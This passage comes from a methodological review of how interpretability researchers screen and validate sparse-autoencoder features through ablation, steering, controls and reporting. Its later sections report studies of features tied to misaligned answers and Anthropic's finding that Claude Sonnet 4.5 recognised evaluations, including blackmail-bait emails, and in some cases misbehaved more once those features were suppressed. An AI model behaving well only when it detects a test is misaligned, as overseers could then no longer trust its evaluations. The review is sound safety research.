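- A candidate is associated with a concept on the discovery events.
- A validated feature keeps that association on the confirmation events. It also has to keep it when the researchers compare events with similar pulse counts, brightness and direction.
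- A causal feature also changes the output of a particular part of the model when the researchers alter it. The change has to exceed a fixed minimum and be at least two standard deviations above the average effect of 20 control interventions on features that fire about as often.

| Step | Features left |
| --- | --- |
| Full SAE | 1,024 |
| Leading features in the rankings for clean and auxiliary events | 13 |
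| Kept after the discovery rules and matched comparisons | 3 |
| Confirmed on held-out events | 3 |
| Causal for the direction estimate | 0 |
| Causal for a separate estimate of the error | 2 |

One of the three, a second feature for clean events, scored below the main threshold of 0.75 AUROC, but the researchers kept it in a secondary category because it passed the matched comparisons.

No feature failed confirmation on the held-out events. The strongest feature, which responds to bright, clean events, had an AUROC of 0.913 on the discovery events and 0.911 on the confirmation events. The auxiliary feature's AUROC rose slightly, from 0.832 to 0.840. The winner's curse is negligible because the discovery set has about 70,000 events. With 5,000 events in each class, the best of 1,024 features unrelated to the class would reach an AUROC of only about 0.52 by chance.

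Matched comparisons were more important, because a large sample doesn't remove confounding. The 1% of events that most activated one rejected feature were clean 15 times as often as events in general. The feature's AUROC was 0.601 but fell to 0.510 in the strictest matched comparison. In a separate search, the activation of 207 features rose or fell steadily with the neutrino's vertical angle, but none of these trends held after matching.

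Removing the bright-clean feature changed the error in the estimated direction by only 0.03°, about the same as removing unrelated features. The researchers then trained a small network to predict the size of that error from the same summary vector. Removing the bright-clean feature raised the predicted error by about a third, and removing the auxiliary feature lowered it slightly. For this network, they removed the secondary feature only together with the bright-clean one, which had almost the same effect as removing the bright-clean feature alone.

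With 20 controls, an ineffective feature has about a 3% chance of exceeding their mean by two standard deviations. This threshold would be too lenient for testing 164 features, but the researchers tested only a few. They also repeated the tests on three more SAEs trained from different random starting points. The bright-clean feature's effect on the predicted error appeared in all four SAEs. The auxiliary feature met every validation rule only in the original SAE, and in the other three its effect on the predicted error did not exceed the minimum. Held-out events couldn't have revealed this dependence on the SAE, because the same SAE processed every event.

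Requiring features to match a concept before intervening on them can also exclude real causes. One feature whose average activation rises with brightness failed the matched comparisons, so the protocol would have ruled out an intervention. The researchers tested it anyway, and removing it increased the direction error by 11° to 15°. They also trained four SAEs to preserve the direction estimate itself and found 39 causal features in total, none of which passed validation for any named concept. The matching requirement is sensible for testing whether the model uses a particular concept, but it would have excluded all 39 features from a search for whatever drives the output.

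## What do a passed and a failed validation show?

A passed ablation is evidence that the model was using a feature on the texts tested, while a passed steering test shows only that the feature's direction can produce the behaviour. Both tests can give misleading results. Ablating a real cause may change nothing if other features compensate, and a strong enough push in a random direction will change what a model writes.

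### What each intervention tests

Suppose a misaligned model answers a question about making money with a plan for a robbery, and a researcher suspects that a feature for contempt helped cause the answer. Ablating the feature tests whether it is necessary for this answer.

Patching uses a second prompt that the model answers harmlessly. If the researcher copies the feature's value from the harmless run into the harmful one and the plan disappears, the plan depended on the difference between the two values. Copying the value from the harmful run into the harmless one tests whether the feature is enough to produce a harmful answer there. The two results can differ. If either of two features is enough to trigger the plan, removing one has no effect but adding one does. If the plan requires both, removing one stops it but adding one doesn't start it.

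Steering resembles copying the value into the harmless run, except that the researcher chooses the strength instead of taking it from a real text.

### Why a failed ablation can hide a cause

The sentence about Mary and John gives an example of a backup. Three attention heads in GPT-2 small help write the correct name, but *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating all three changed the logit gap between the right and wrong names by only 0.28, from an original 2.57. Eight other heads had compensated. Ablating the three heads together with these eight did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

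Testing one component at a time may not find such backups. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as an irrelevant component while the main components work. They therefore ablate the main heads first, then measure how much the ablation effect of every other head grows. Ranking the 141 remaining heads by this growth separated the eight known backups from the rest with an AUROC of 0.941. The best gradient ranking on the unaltered model, AtP* with GradDrop, reached 0.665.

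As a control, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the real set in depth, damage to the answer and overall change in the output. Ablating these sets first gave an average AUROC of only 0.40, so the growth in the backups' effects depended on which heads were ablated, not just on how much the ablation disrupted the model.

The method requires the researcher to know the main components already, and it takes two forward passes per candidate, which is too many for millions of SAE features. A version that needs less compute compares gradient estimates before and after the first ablation, and its AUROC was almost as high, at 0.938. The candidates were all attention heads, so these results don't show how well either version works on SAE features.

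In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) dispute that backups switch on when something fails. They studied how four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the margin in favour of the correct verdict. Ahmad and colleagues gradually changed these neurons' activations and measured how the contributions of 81 later neurons and directions responded. For 52 of them, the contribution rose steadily as the main signal weakened. The researchers call these components counterweights because many of them already oppose the verdict in the unaltered model, and weakening the main neurons reduces that opposition.

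Suppose a main neuron adds 2.0 to the margin and a counterweight subtracts 0.8 in response. Ablating the neuron removes both contributions, so the margin falls by only 1.2, which is the correct total effect but understates what the neuron itself adds. A test of single components can find the counterweight, because ablating it should raise the margin, but would miss a fully dormant backup, since ablating that would have no effect.

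The evidence for counterweights is fairly strong on this task. Straight lines fitted to three levels of the main signal predicted the responses at two levels in between, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. But Ahmad and colleagues selected the 81 components because their directions promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. They also tested ten heads in GPT-2's circuit for the Mary and John sentence, and seven behaved as counterweights. These results don't rule out dormant backups in other circuits.

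An ablation can also change a component by the wrong amount. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 4 on the false version. Setting it to 5, the midpoint, removes the distinction between them. Setting it to 0 puts it 5 below the midpoint, when the false statement puts it only 1 below. This pushes the model strongly towards "false", which works against the correct verdict on the true statement but strengthens it on the false one. Averaging over both kinds of statement could therefore make an important neuron appear to have little effect.

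Zero is a more natural value for SAE features, but ablating them has other problems. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Many Are My Names* that feature splitting can leave related features in place after a researcher ablates one, and that the model can recover the same information from other tokens. In a preliminary check, they found that ablating a single feature rarely changed the behaviour they had tied to it. If they had tied the two together by steering, another explanation is that the feature could produce the behaviour but the model wasn't relying on it.

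### Steering in both directions

Danilov and colleagues looked for features that distinguish the default assistant voice of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, from the personas it plays and the characters in its stories. They chose steering over ablation because adding a direction can have a visible effect even when other features carry the same information. They steered each feature in both directions to see what it suppresses as well as what it promotes. For some features, positive steering made the text more literary, and negative steering made a persona step out of its role and talk like the assistant.

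Negative steering differs from ablation because subtracting a feature's direction from the model's activations can change behaviour even on text where the feature is inactive. That change may come from something else the model represents in the opposite direction, so it doesn't show that the feature was contributing to the original behaviour.

Danilov and colleagues sampled three answers to each of 12 prompts in both directions, or 72 answers per feature, to avoid relying on one lucky answer. They grouped the answers by direction and by type of prompt (assistant, persona or story), which gave six groups of 12. A feature passed if at least two groups each had 10 or more answers that showed the effect. Each group contained three answers to each of four prompts, so reaching 10 required the effect to appear on all four prompts.

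Repeated sampling doesn't correct for an intervention that is too strong, because the excess strength affects every sample. Danilov and colleagues added or subtracted twice the feature's peak activation at every token, although many features are normally active on only a few tokens. They therefore ran the same test on 50 random directions per layer, at strengths drawn from those used for the real features. The table also gives the share of passing directions whose effects were too weak or too inconsistent to classify.

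| Layer | Random directions that passed | Unclassifiable, random directions | Unclassifiable, selected features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 36 of 50 (72%) | 69% | 26% |
| 17 | 30 of 50 (60%) | 77% | 26% |
| 22 | 20 of 50 (40%) | 85% | 21% |

Passing this test is therefore weak evidence that a feature has a special role. The kind of effect is more informative. Fifteen of the 529 selected features brought out the assistant's voice or traits, while none of the 86 passing random directions did. If random directions had this effect as often as the selected features in the same layer, the expected number among the 86 would be about 3.5, and the chance of finding none would be about 3%.

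The test probably passed so many random directions because it accepted any consistent change. A language model compared the steered answers with unsteered ones and described the most coherent difference it found. It was fairly accurate at recognising that difference in individual answers, with a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.98 on the 191 answers that Danilov and colleagues checked by hand. But strong steering nearly always produces some difference to describe. A test for one effect chosen in advance is harder to pass by accident. When Vetter and colleagues steered with random features and counted only misaligned answers, almost none of the features had an effect.

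### Matching the size of the change

A random control is informative only if it changes the model about as much as the real intervention. For steering, the random direction needs the same length as the real one. For ablation, the random features need to be about as active as the selected ones, as in the matched sets used in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*. In one experiment from that paper, ablating nine selected features cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating the matched sets left it at 93.6% on average.

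That study also added the SAE's reconstruction error back after each ablation. Otherwise, replacing the activation vector with the SAE's reconstruction could lower accuracy even without an ablation.

*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) uses a more closely matched control for ablating whole blocks of a vision model. The control makes a change of the same size in the same position but removes its relation to what the block computed. One version keeps the magnitude of the change in each channel and alters only the signs. If the control does as much damage as the real ablation, the damage is not evidence that the block's content mattered.

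A direction can also have an effect because it overlaps with what the researcher measures. In a separate experiment, Danilov and colleagues measured how far steering moved the model's activations along a line from the assistant to the personas. Any direction that points partly along that line will produce some shift, so they used 40 random SAE features to estimate the shift expected from a given overlap and subtracted it from their results. After this correction, the features that had brought out the assistant under negative steering still moved the activations along the line, at a quarter or half of the typical peak activation. This is better evidence of a specific effect than the test at twice the peak.

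### A toy model with known features

When a candidate feature fails validation in a real model, it is hard to tell whether the candidate or the test was wrong, because nobody knows the model's true features. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, avoids this problem by using a small artificial network that compresses 32 input numbers into eight and then reconstructs them. Each input stands for a concept with a known direction. The network learned to represent only 22 of the 32 concepts.

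Bal trained SAEs with 128 features on the compressed numbers. The screen matched each of the 22 concepts with the SAE feature whose decoder direction had the highest absolute cosine with the concept's direction. For validation, Bal presented one concept at a time, ablated the matched feature and calculated

ablation specificity = fall in the concept's output / average change in the other concepts' outputs

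A specificity near 1 means that the ablation affected the intended concept about as much as the others. Bal compared a good SAE, which allows four active features at a time, with a deliberately degraded one, which allows 13. Across both SAEs, cosine similarity correlated with the logarithm of specificity at 0.657, so closer matches tended to have more specific effects, but with large exceptions. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the correlation must either leave out the matches with no effect or depend on how Bal adjusted them.

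The median specificity was 168.8 in the good SAE and zero in the degraded one. In the degraded SAE, 17 of the 22 matched features had no effect when ablated because they never activated when their concept was present. Only one of the 17 had a cosine above the usual cut-off of 0.90, so a screen using that cut-off would have rejected the other 16. Bal's abstract, however, describes the result as up to 77% of the features that passed the cut-off.

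The good SAE had only two inactive matches out of 22, but both had cosines above 0.9999, which makes them more worrying for a screen. Bal later retrained both SAEs with settings that make the results exactly repeatable. The good SAE again had two inactive matches out of 22, and the degraded one had three among the 18 that passed the cut-off. Among the features that did activate, cosine predicted specificity better in the good SAE (r = 0.859) than in the degraded one (r = 0.471), so the screen was less reliable on the degraded SAE, where a researcher would need it most.

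The near-perfect matches failed because the network had stored some pairs of concepts in opposite directions along the same line, and the SAE learned one feature for each line. The feature's activation can't be negative, so it is active for one concept of the pair and never for the other, although the absolute cosine between its direction and each concept's direction is close to 1. Ablating the feature does nothing to the second concept, but subtracting the feature's direction switches that concept on, with a steering specificity of up to 310.

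Bal calls the two abilities reading and writing. A feature works for reading a concept if it activates when the concept is present and ablating it affects that concept. It works for writing if steering with it changes the concept's output. In five cases across the retrained SAEs, the matched feature worked for writing but not for reading, so a researcher could steer with it but couldn't use it to monitor the concept. The toy audit doesn't report the reverse case, but Arad and colleagues' "primary" feature in Gemma is close to it, because it detects the word without producing it.

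Researchers can easily detect many of these failures without an intervention, by checking whether the feature is active on texts that contain the concept.

Bal also tried the audit on a published SAE for one layer of GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts such as astronomy and law. Only seven concepts had a matching feature with a cosine of at least 0.5, a lower cut-off than in the toy model. One of those seven features (14%) never activated. With so few features, the 95% confidence interval runs from below 1% to 58%. Bal recorded activations only at the last token of each prompt, so that feature might have activated earlier in a prompt.

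The matching was also much rougher than in the toy model. Bal estimated each concept's direction from eight prompts that contained the concept and eight that did not. One SAE feature was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. The median ablation specificity of the seven matches was 1.63, with a confidence interval from 0.05 to 5.34, so it is unclear whether ablating them affected their own concepts more than the others.

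The toy audit shows that a nearly perfect geometric match can fail an ablation, but its failure rates don't carry over to language models. It covers 22 concepts and one training run for each retrained SAE. Bal also presented the concepts one at a time, so the audit couldn't measure how features interact when several are active.

### Ablating features together

Kendiukhov tested for interactions in Geneformer, the single-cell model that also supplied the exhaustive test of one layer. The study ablated eight sets of three features, alone and in every combination, in 200 cells each. Seven of the sets contained features for related biological processes. The measure of interaction was

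ratio = |d_ABC| / (|d_A| + |d_B| + |d_C|)

where each d is the effect on a later feature of ablating the features named. The ratio was 0.74 for pairs and 0.59 for triplets from the same pathway. Of 5,000 effects measured for the triplets, the joint effect exceeded the sum in only seven.

Kendiukhov calls this redundancy and suggests that each feature carries a copy of the same information. But if one copy could replace another, ablating either alone would do little. The next table shows how two invented features could combine. Each effect is the drop in output from 1.

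| How A and B contribute | A ablated | B ablated | Both ablated | Joint effect and sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each adds half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Equal |
| The model needs both | 1 | 1 | 1 | Joint effect is half the sum |
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | Joint effect is larger |

A ratio below 1 shows overlapping effects, as in the second row, where the two ablations do some of the same damage. A hidden backup makes the joint effect larger than the sum, as in the third row. GPT-2's name circuit showed that pattern, but Geneformer showed almost none of it. The sets combined features from layers 0, 5 and 11, so some may form a chain in which ablating an early feature also weakens later ones, which would produce overlap even if no feature duplicated another.

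Even the overlap is uncertain, because of how Kendiukhov measures effects. According to the earlier Geneformer study, d is the average change across cells divided by a standard deviation, which appears to be that of the same changes. Suppose two ablations have equal effects that add exactly but vary independently from cell to cell. Ablating both doubles the average change but multiplies the standard deviation by √2, so the ratio of the combined d to the sum of the separate d values is √2/2, or 0.71. For three features it is √3/3, or 0.58.

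Kendiukhov's ratios of 0.74 and 0.59 are close to these values, so they could arise without any interaction. The one triplet that combined different pathways had a similar ratio, 0.56, which also fits this explanation. If the effects vary together across cells, however, simple addition would give a ratio nearer to 1, and the low ratios would be evidence of real overlap. Comparing the average changes before dividing by the standard deviation would settle the question, because without an interaction those averages add exactly.

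### Interpreting screen and validation results together

The likely explanations for a validation result depend partly on where the screen had ranked the feature.

| Screen rank | Validation | Explanations to consider | Useful checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | Passed | The feature causes the behaviour; the push was too strong; the result was due to chance | Random directions or features of matched strength; new prompts |
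| High | Failed | The feature only accompanies the behaviour; it was inactive during the ablation; other features compensated; the steering had the wrong strength or sign | Activity on the test texts; joint ablation with similar features; steering at several strengths in both directions |
| Low | Passed | The screen missed a cause; the direction can produce the behaviour but the model doesn't normally use it; the result was due to chance | A different screening score; ablation where the feature is active; a repeat on new prompts |
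| Low | Failed | The feature is irrelevant; it is a dormant backup; the test was too insensitive | Ablation after removing the main features; the same test on a known cause |

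## What should the record of a two-stage pipeline contain?

To choose between these explanations, a reader has to know how the researchers found the feature and what happened to the other candidates. A rise in the share of harmful answers from 10% to 22% on 100 completions is strong evidence that steering has an effect if the researchers tested only one feature, but much weaker evidence if the feature was the best of 1,000 they tested.

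| Item | Why a reader needs it |
| --- | --- |
| Exact model and SAE versions, and the layer | A feature's number means nothing in another SAE, and features need validating again after retraining |
| Candidate pool and filters | A cause that a filter removed can't appear in the results |
| Screening score and its data | Other scores or other texts can produce a different shortlist |
| Cut-off, and when the researchers fixed it | A cut-off chosen after validation can flatter the screen |
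| Number of candidates tested | The chance of a false positive grows with the number of tests |
| Number that failed | Without it, nobody can calculate the screen's precision |
| Intervention, strength and outcome measure | Ablation and steering support different claims, and strong steering nearly always changes something |
| Validation prompts | Prompts that also served for selection can inflate the effect |
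| Controls | Random directions or features show how large an effect to expect from any change of that size |
| Sample of rejects | The top of the list provides no evidence about recall |

The record should include the date the cut-off was chosen, because choosing it after the results are in can change the screen's reported precision a great deal. Suppose a researcher steers with 1,000 features, and 20 of the screen's top 50 pass but only 5 of the other 950 do. The screen's precision is 40% with a cut-off of 50 and 2.5% with a cut-off of 1,000. Both figures are correct, but if the researcher chose 50 after seeing that the passes clustered there, the screen will probably do worse on the next behaviour.

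### The data behind the shortlist

*From Correlation to Cause*, an independent researcher's preprint from May 2026, shows how much a shortlist can depend on the screening data. It studies GPT-2 small on sentences like the one about Mary and John, using an SAE with 1,024 features. The screen used 16 names and looked for features that were much more active when a particular name was the correct answer than when it was the wrong one. For each of eight new names, the feature that responded most strongly was outside the original top ten. One feature dominated for Anna, Mark, Tim and Kate, another for Lucy and Emma, and a third for Peter and Paul. A report that listed the top ten as "the name features" without listing the 16 names would be misleading.

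Researchers also build shortlists by reading descriptions of features, as Vetter and colleagues did. Automated interpretability scores rate such descriptions by how well they predict a feature's activation on new texts. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how far four such scores depend on choices that have nothing to do with the feature:

- Simulation predicts how active the feature is on each piece of text.
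- Detection separates texts that activate the feature from texts that don't.
- Fuzzing judges whether the marked tokens in a text fit the description.
- Purity measures whether the texts that activate the feature most strongly are the ones that express the described concept.

They scored about 250 features in each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They tried four text corpora, five random draws of ten example texts from the 100 that activate a feature most, two models for writing the description, and three paraphrases of the description. For comparison, they also tried three SAE architectures.

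The next table gives the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. A value of 1 means every feature keeps its score when the researcher changes the item in the left column. Van der Ben and colleagues treat values below 0.5 as poor. The first number in each cell is for Pythia and the second is for Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
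| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Draw of example texts | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Describing model | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

For simulation, detection and purity, the top ten features from two draws of example texts from the same corpus overlapped about as much as two random lists would. With 250 features, random lists of ten share 0.4 features on average.

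Some disagreement between corpora is legitimate, because a feature for programming code should score differently on Wikipedia. But even two corpora of general web text produced top-ten lists that overlapped no more than expected by chance. The descriptions stayed similar even when the scores varied a lot, so comparing descriptions would not have revealed the problem.

In both models, the pipeline choices together accounted for more of the variation in each score than the SAE architecture did. For simulation in Pythia, the draw accounted for 59% and the architecture for less than 7%. The architecture's largest share was 11%, for detection in Apertus, where the corpus accounted for 50%. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that differences between published SAEs may reflect the pipeline instead of the SAE.

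That conclusion is stronger for single features than for whole SAEs. Average scores were fairly stable, with detection in Pythia ranging only from 0.655 to 0.688 across the four corpora. Much of the variation therefore probably comes from individual features' scores rising and falling, which largely cancels out in an average over 250 features but not for a researcher who sends the ten best-described features on to validation.

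One proposed checklist includes the corpus, the number of example texts and how the researchers selected them, the number of draws, the describing model's version, and at least one measure of stability. The same proposal includes repeating the scoring on new draws and treating the shortlist as unreliable if the original and new shortlists overlap less than twice as much as expected by chance. This threshold is too lenient for short lists. With 250 features, pairs of top-ten lists could pass by sharing an average of 0.8 features. Reporting the number of shared features would be more informative than reporting only a pass.

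### Predictions and repeated attempts

A researcher who writes down predictions before collecting data can't later adjust them to fit the results. *From Correlation to Cause* makes this the first of five stages: registering hypotheses and the criteria for success or failure, extracting candidate features, testing them causally, checking them under changed conditions, and using them in deployment.

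Registering predictions achieves little if they are vague, as the preprint's own predictions show. The preprint announces five hypotheses but lists seven. One is that the features may be necessary, contribute without being necessary, or only correlate with the answer, which covers nearly every possible result. Another is that the features "may not" survive a change of prompts. A more useful prediction would have been that ablating each of the top ten features lowers the logit gap between the two names by at least 0.5 on prompts whose answer is that feature's name. By the preprint's figures, three of the ten features would have failed this test.

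Readers can work this out because the preprint has a table of results for every feature it ablated individually. They can also use the table to check the claim that highly selective features have weaker causal effects. The correlation is −0.56, which is not significant at the 5% level with only ten features. The third-smallest effect in the table belongs to the least selective feature, although according to the text the three most selective features had the three smallest effects.

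The measured effects also vary between experiments. Ablating the feature for "Sid" lowers the logit gap by 0.34 in that table and by 0.85 in a later test on ordinary prompts, and the effects of two other features also differ between the two. Using the later values for all three shrinks the correlation to about −0.07. A reader would need the exact prompts behind each measurement to know which figure to trust.

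Registration doesn't help when an automated system keeps revising its answer until it passes. The agent in *From Input to Output* describes what activates a feature, what the feature promotes and how the two are connected. It can revise these descriptions for up to ten rounds and keeps the best version. Across 250 features, the share that met every criterion rose from 8% at the first attempt to 80% at the end, after an average of 2.9 rounds. Much of this may be real improvement, but repeated attempts also give a poor description more chances to pass by luck. A reader who sees only the final version can't tell how many attempts it took.

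The researchers told a comparison agent, based on Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, to give every run its own numbered folder and not to repeat steps inside an old one. After each round, the agent had to record the scores, what it had changed and why. They wrote these rules only for the agent, but the rules would suit human researchers just as well. Someone who tries six steering strengths and three sets of prompts has made up to 18 attempts, and a numbered log makes them easy to count.

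### Failures and separate results

Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, studied how genomics researchers report their interpretations of machine-learning models. They searched for papers published between 2010 and 2025 and used a language model to extract details from 3,575 of them. One of the three checked 100 papers by hand and agreed with 98% of the extracted answers.

Most papers (86%) used a single interpretation method. Nearly half judged the results by eye, and only 2.81%, or about 100 papers, tested them in laboratory experiments. Most reported one to three successful examples, usually without saying whether the researchers had looked at others or whether any had failed. Without that information, readers can't tell whether three successes came from three attempts, which would be encouraging, or from 300, which would suggest that the method rarely works.

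Zhou and colleagues tested five methods on models that predict where proteins bind to DNA, and found that a few examples can be misleading. For two of the five proteins, the region a method highlighted almost never matched the known binding site, yet examples that looked successful were still easy to find. The methods also disagreed with each other, with an average rank correlation of at most 0.37 between any two. Zhou and colleagues want reporting to be more like that of clinical trials, which disclose harmful side effects as well as benefits. Their counts mostly concern methods that explain which parts of an input matter, so they don't show how often researchers studying SAE features leave out failures.

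A record should also keep the results of different tests apart. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI agents find features for 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text or tax filings. For each concept, an agent searches 131,072 features at one layer of Gemma-2-9B and submits one. The activation score measures how well this feature separates texts that contain the concept from texts that don't, from 0 for chance to 100 for perfect separation. The steering score, also out of 100, measures how much of the concept appears in answers steered with the feature, minus the amount in a control. The benchmark has two controls, unsteered answers and answers steered with a random vector of the same length, and subtracts whichever contains more of the concept.

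The best agent on activation scored 92.9, close to the 98.9 for expert-chosen features. The best agent on steering scored only 31.5, compared with 57.8 for the experts' features. The steering comparison may be partly unfair to the agents, because at least one of the experts' features came from a public collection of steering presets. The strength of the agents' features was set using five separate prompts, while the experts' features kept a fixed strength.

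The benchmark also computes an overall score by averaging the scores for activation, steering and how highly the feature ranks among all those active on the concept. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost the same steering scores, 30.3 and 30.2, but overall scores of 65.8 and 57.3. The overall score would mislead someone choosing between them for steering, but Tan and colleagues also publish each part separately.

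### The record for OpenAI's December 2025 post

Dupre la Tour and Mossing found that attribution produced a better shortlist than activation difference. The next table fills in the record from the main text of their post.

| Item | Status | What the main text gives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model and SAE versions | Not stated | The models' behaviour, but not their names |
| Candidate pool | Partly stated | "Typically" 2 million features, at a middle layer |
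| Filters before ranking | Not stated | |
| Screening score | Stated | The full formula, with its derivation |
| Screening data | Partly stated | 35 and 148 pairs of completions, but not the prompts or the texts behind the average activations |
| Cut-off | Stated | The top 100 by each score |
| When they fixed the cut-off | Not stated | |
| Number tested | Partly stated | 100 features per list, but not how many were on both |
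| Number that failed | Not stated | "Many" features on the attribution list worked |
| Intervention | Stated | Subtracting features in the misaligned model and adding them in an aligned one |
| Steering strength | Not stated | |
| Outcome measure | Partly stated | Grades from GPT-5, but not the number of completions per feature |
| Separate validation prompts | Not stated | |
| Controls | Partly stated | The typical range of effects from random features, but not how many they tried |
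| Sample of rejects | Not stated | |

The missing items matter more for some of the post's claims than for others. The model's name matters little in judging whether attribution beat activation difference, since both lists were for the same models. The number of failures matters far more. If 30 features on one list passed and 20 on the other, equally good lists would show a gap that large by chance about one time in ten. If 40 and 10 passed, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

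To judge the "provocative" feature, readers need the number of completions and the steering strength. The feature was the strongest of up to 200, so its measured rise of 53 percentage points is probably somewhat too high, and readers could use the number of completions to estimate by how much. Noise alone is unlikely to explain such a large rise. Without the steering strength, other researchers can't repeat the test or judge how far steering pushed the model from its normal state.

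The post also gives examples of words that nine of the first 15 features promote, including "murdering", "fraudulent" and "satan". The other six features may be just as closely related to misalignment, or not related at all. A table with the rank, top words and steering effects of all 200 entries would show whether they are related and provide the missing count of failures. Dupre la Tour and Mossing must already have had most of these numbers to compare the lists.

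### Feature steering in system cards

A developer's claims about features can also influence how people judge a new model's safety. Developers describe their safety tests in system cards, reports they publish with their models. Outside accounts of Anthropic's tests on two Claude models partly describe how it chose the features.

Anthropic examined Claude Sonnet 4.5's features related to being tested. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, these features became active more often over the course of post-training. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that they were also active on a set of emails designed to trick the model into blackmail. When Anthropic suppressed the features by steering, the model mentioned being tested much less often and in some cases misbehaved more, though it was still at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models.

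The result suggests that recognising a test made the model behave better. But subtracting any direction strongly enough can disrupt a model, which might also increase misbehaviour. To tell these explanations apart, a reader needs to know how many test-related features Anthropic considered, how it chose which to suppress, how strongly it steered, and what happened when it suppressed unrelated features by the same amount.

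*White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary, describes the screen more directly for Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026. Anthropic trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model and used gradient attribution to identify "causally important" features. This identifies the score, but the record should also state which of these features Anthropic tested by intervention and how many failed. The SAE came from a snapshot of the model during post-training, so readers also need to know whether Anthropic checked that the features still worked in the final version.

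### What a record costs

Most of the items take almost no effort to record, because the researcher already has them when the pipeline finishes. The versions, filters, score, cut-off and strength fit in a short settings file, and the results for 100 features fit in a table. Recording them later is much harder, because people forget which attempts they abandoned.

The items that take the most work are those that require new experiments. At 240 graded answers per feature and one steering strength, validating the top 100 features takes 24,000 answers. Steering with 50 random features as a control adds 12,000, and testing 300 rejects adds 72,000, three times the original validation. Testing a sample of rejects is worth that effort if the researcher claims to have found all or most of the causes. It is hard to justify if the researcher claims only that one feature has an effect, because the same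 effort would be more useful for running controls and generating new completions for that feature.

Exploratory work needs only a shorter record. A researcher looking for ideas can't predict which features will be interesting, so they shouldn't have to register hypotheses first. A single sentence can be enough, such as "We tried about 20 features by hand, and three seemed to work at a strength of 8." Readers can see from this that the three are candidates, and roughly how much searching produced them. If the researcher later wants to claim that one of them causes the behaviour, they can fix the strength and the pass mark then, before testing the feature on new prompts.

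Developers may have good reasons to withhold some items. Publishing the prompts that produce dangerous answers could help people misuse a model, and the model's exact version may be a trade secret. Neither reason applies to the number of features tested, the number that failed or the results of the controls, so developers could publish those and let an outside auditor check the rest.
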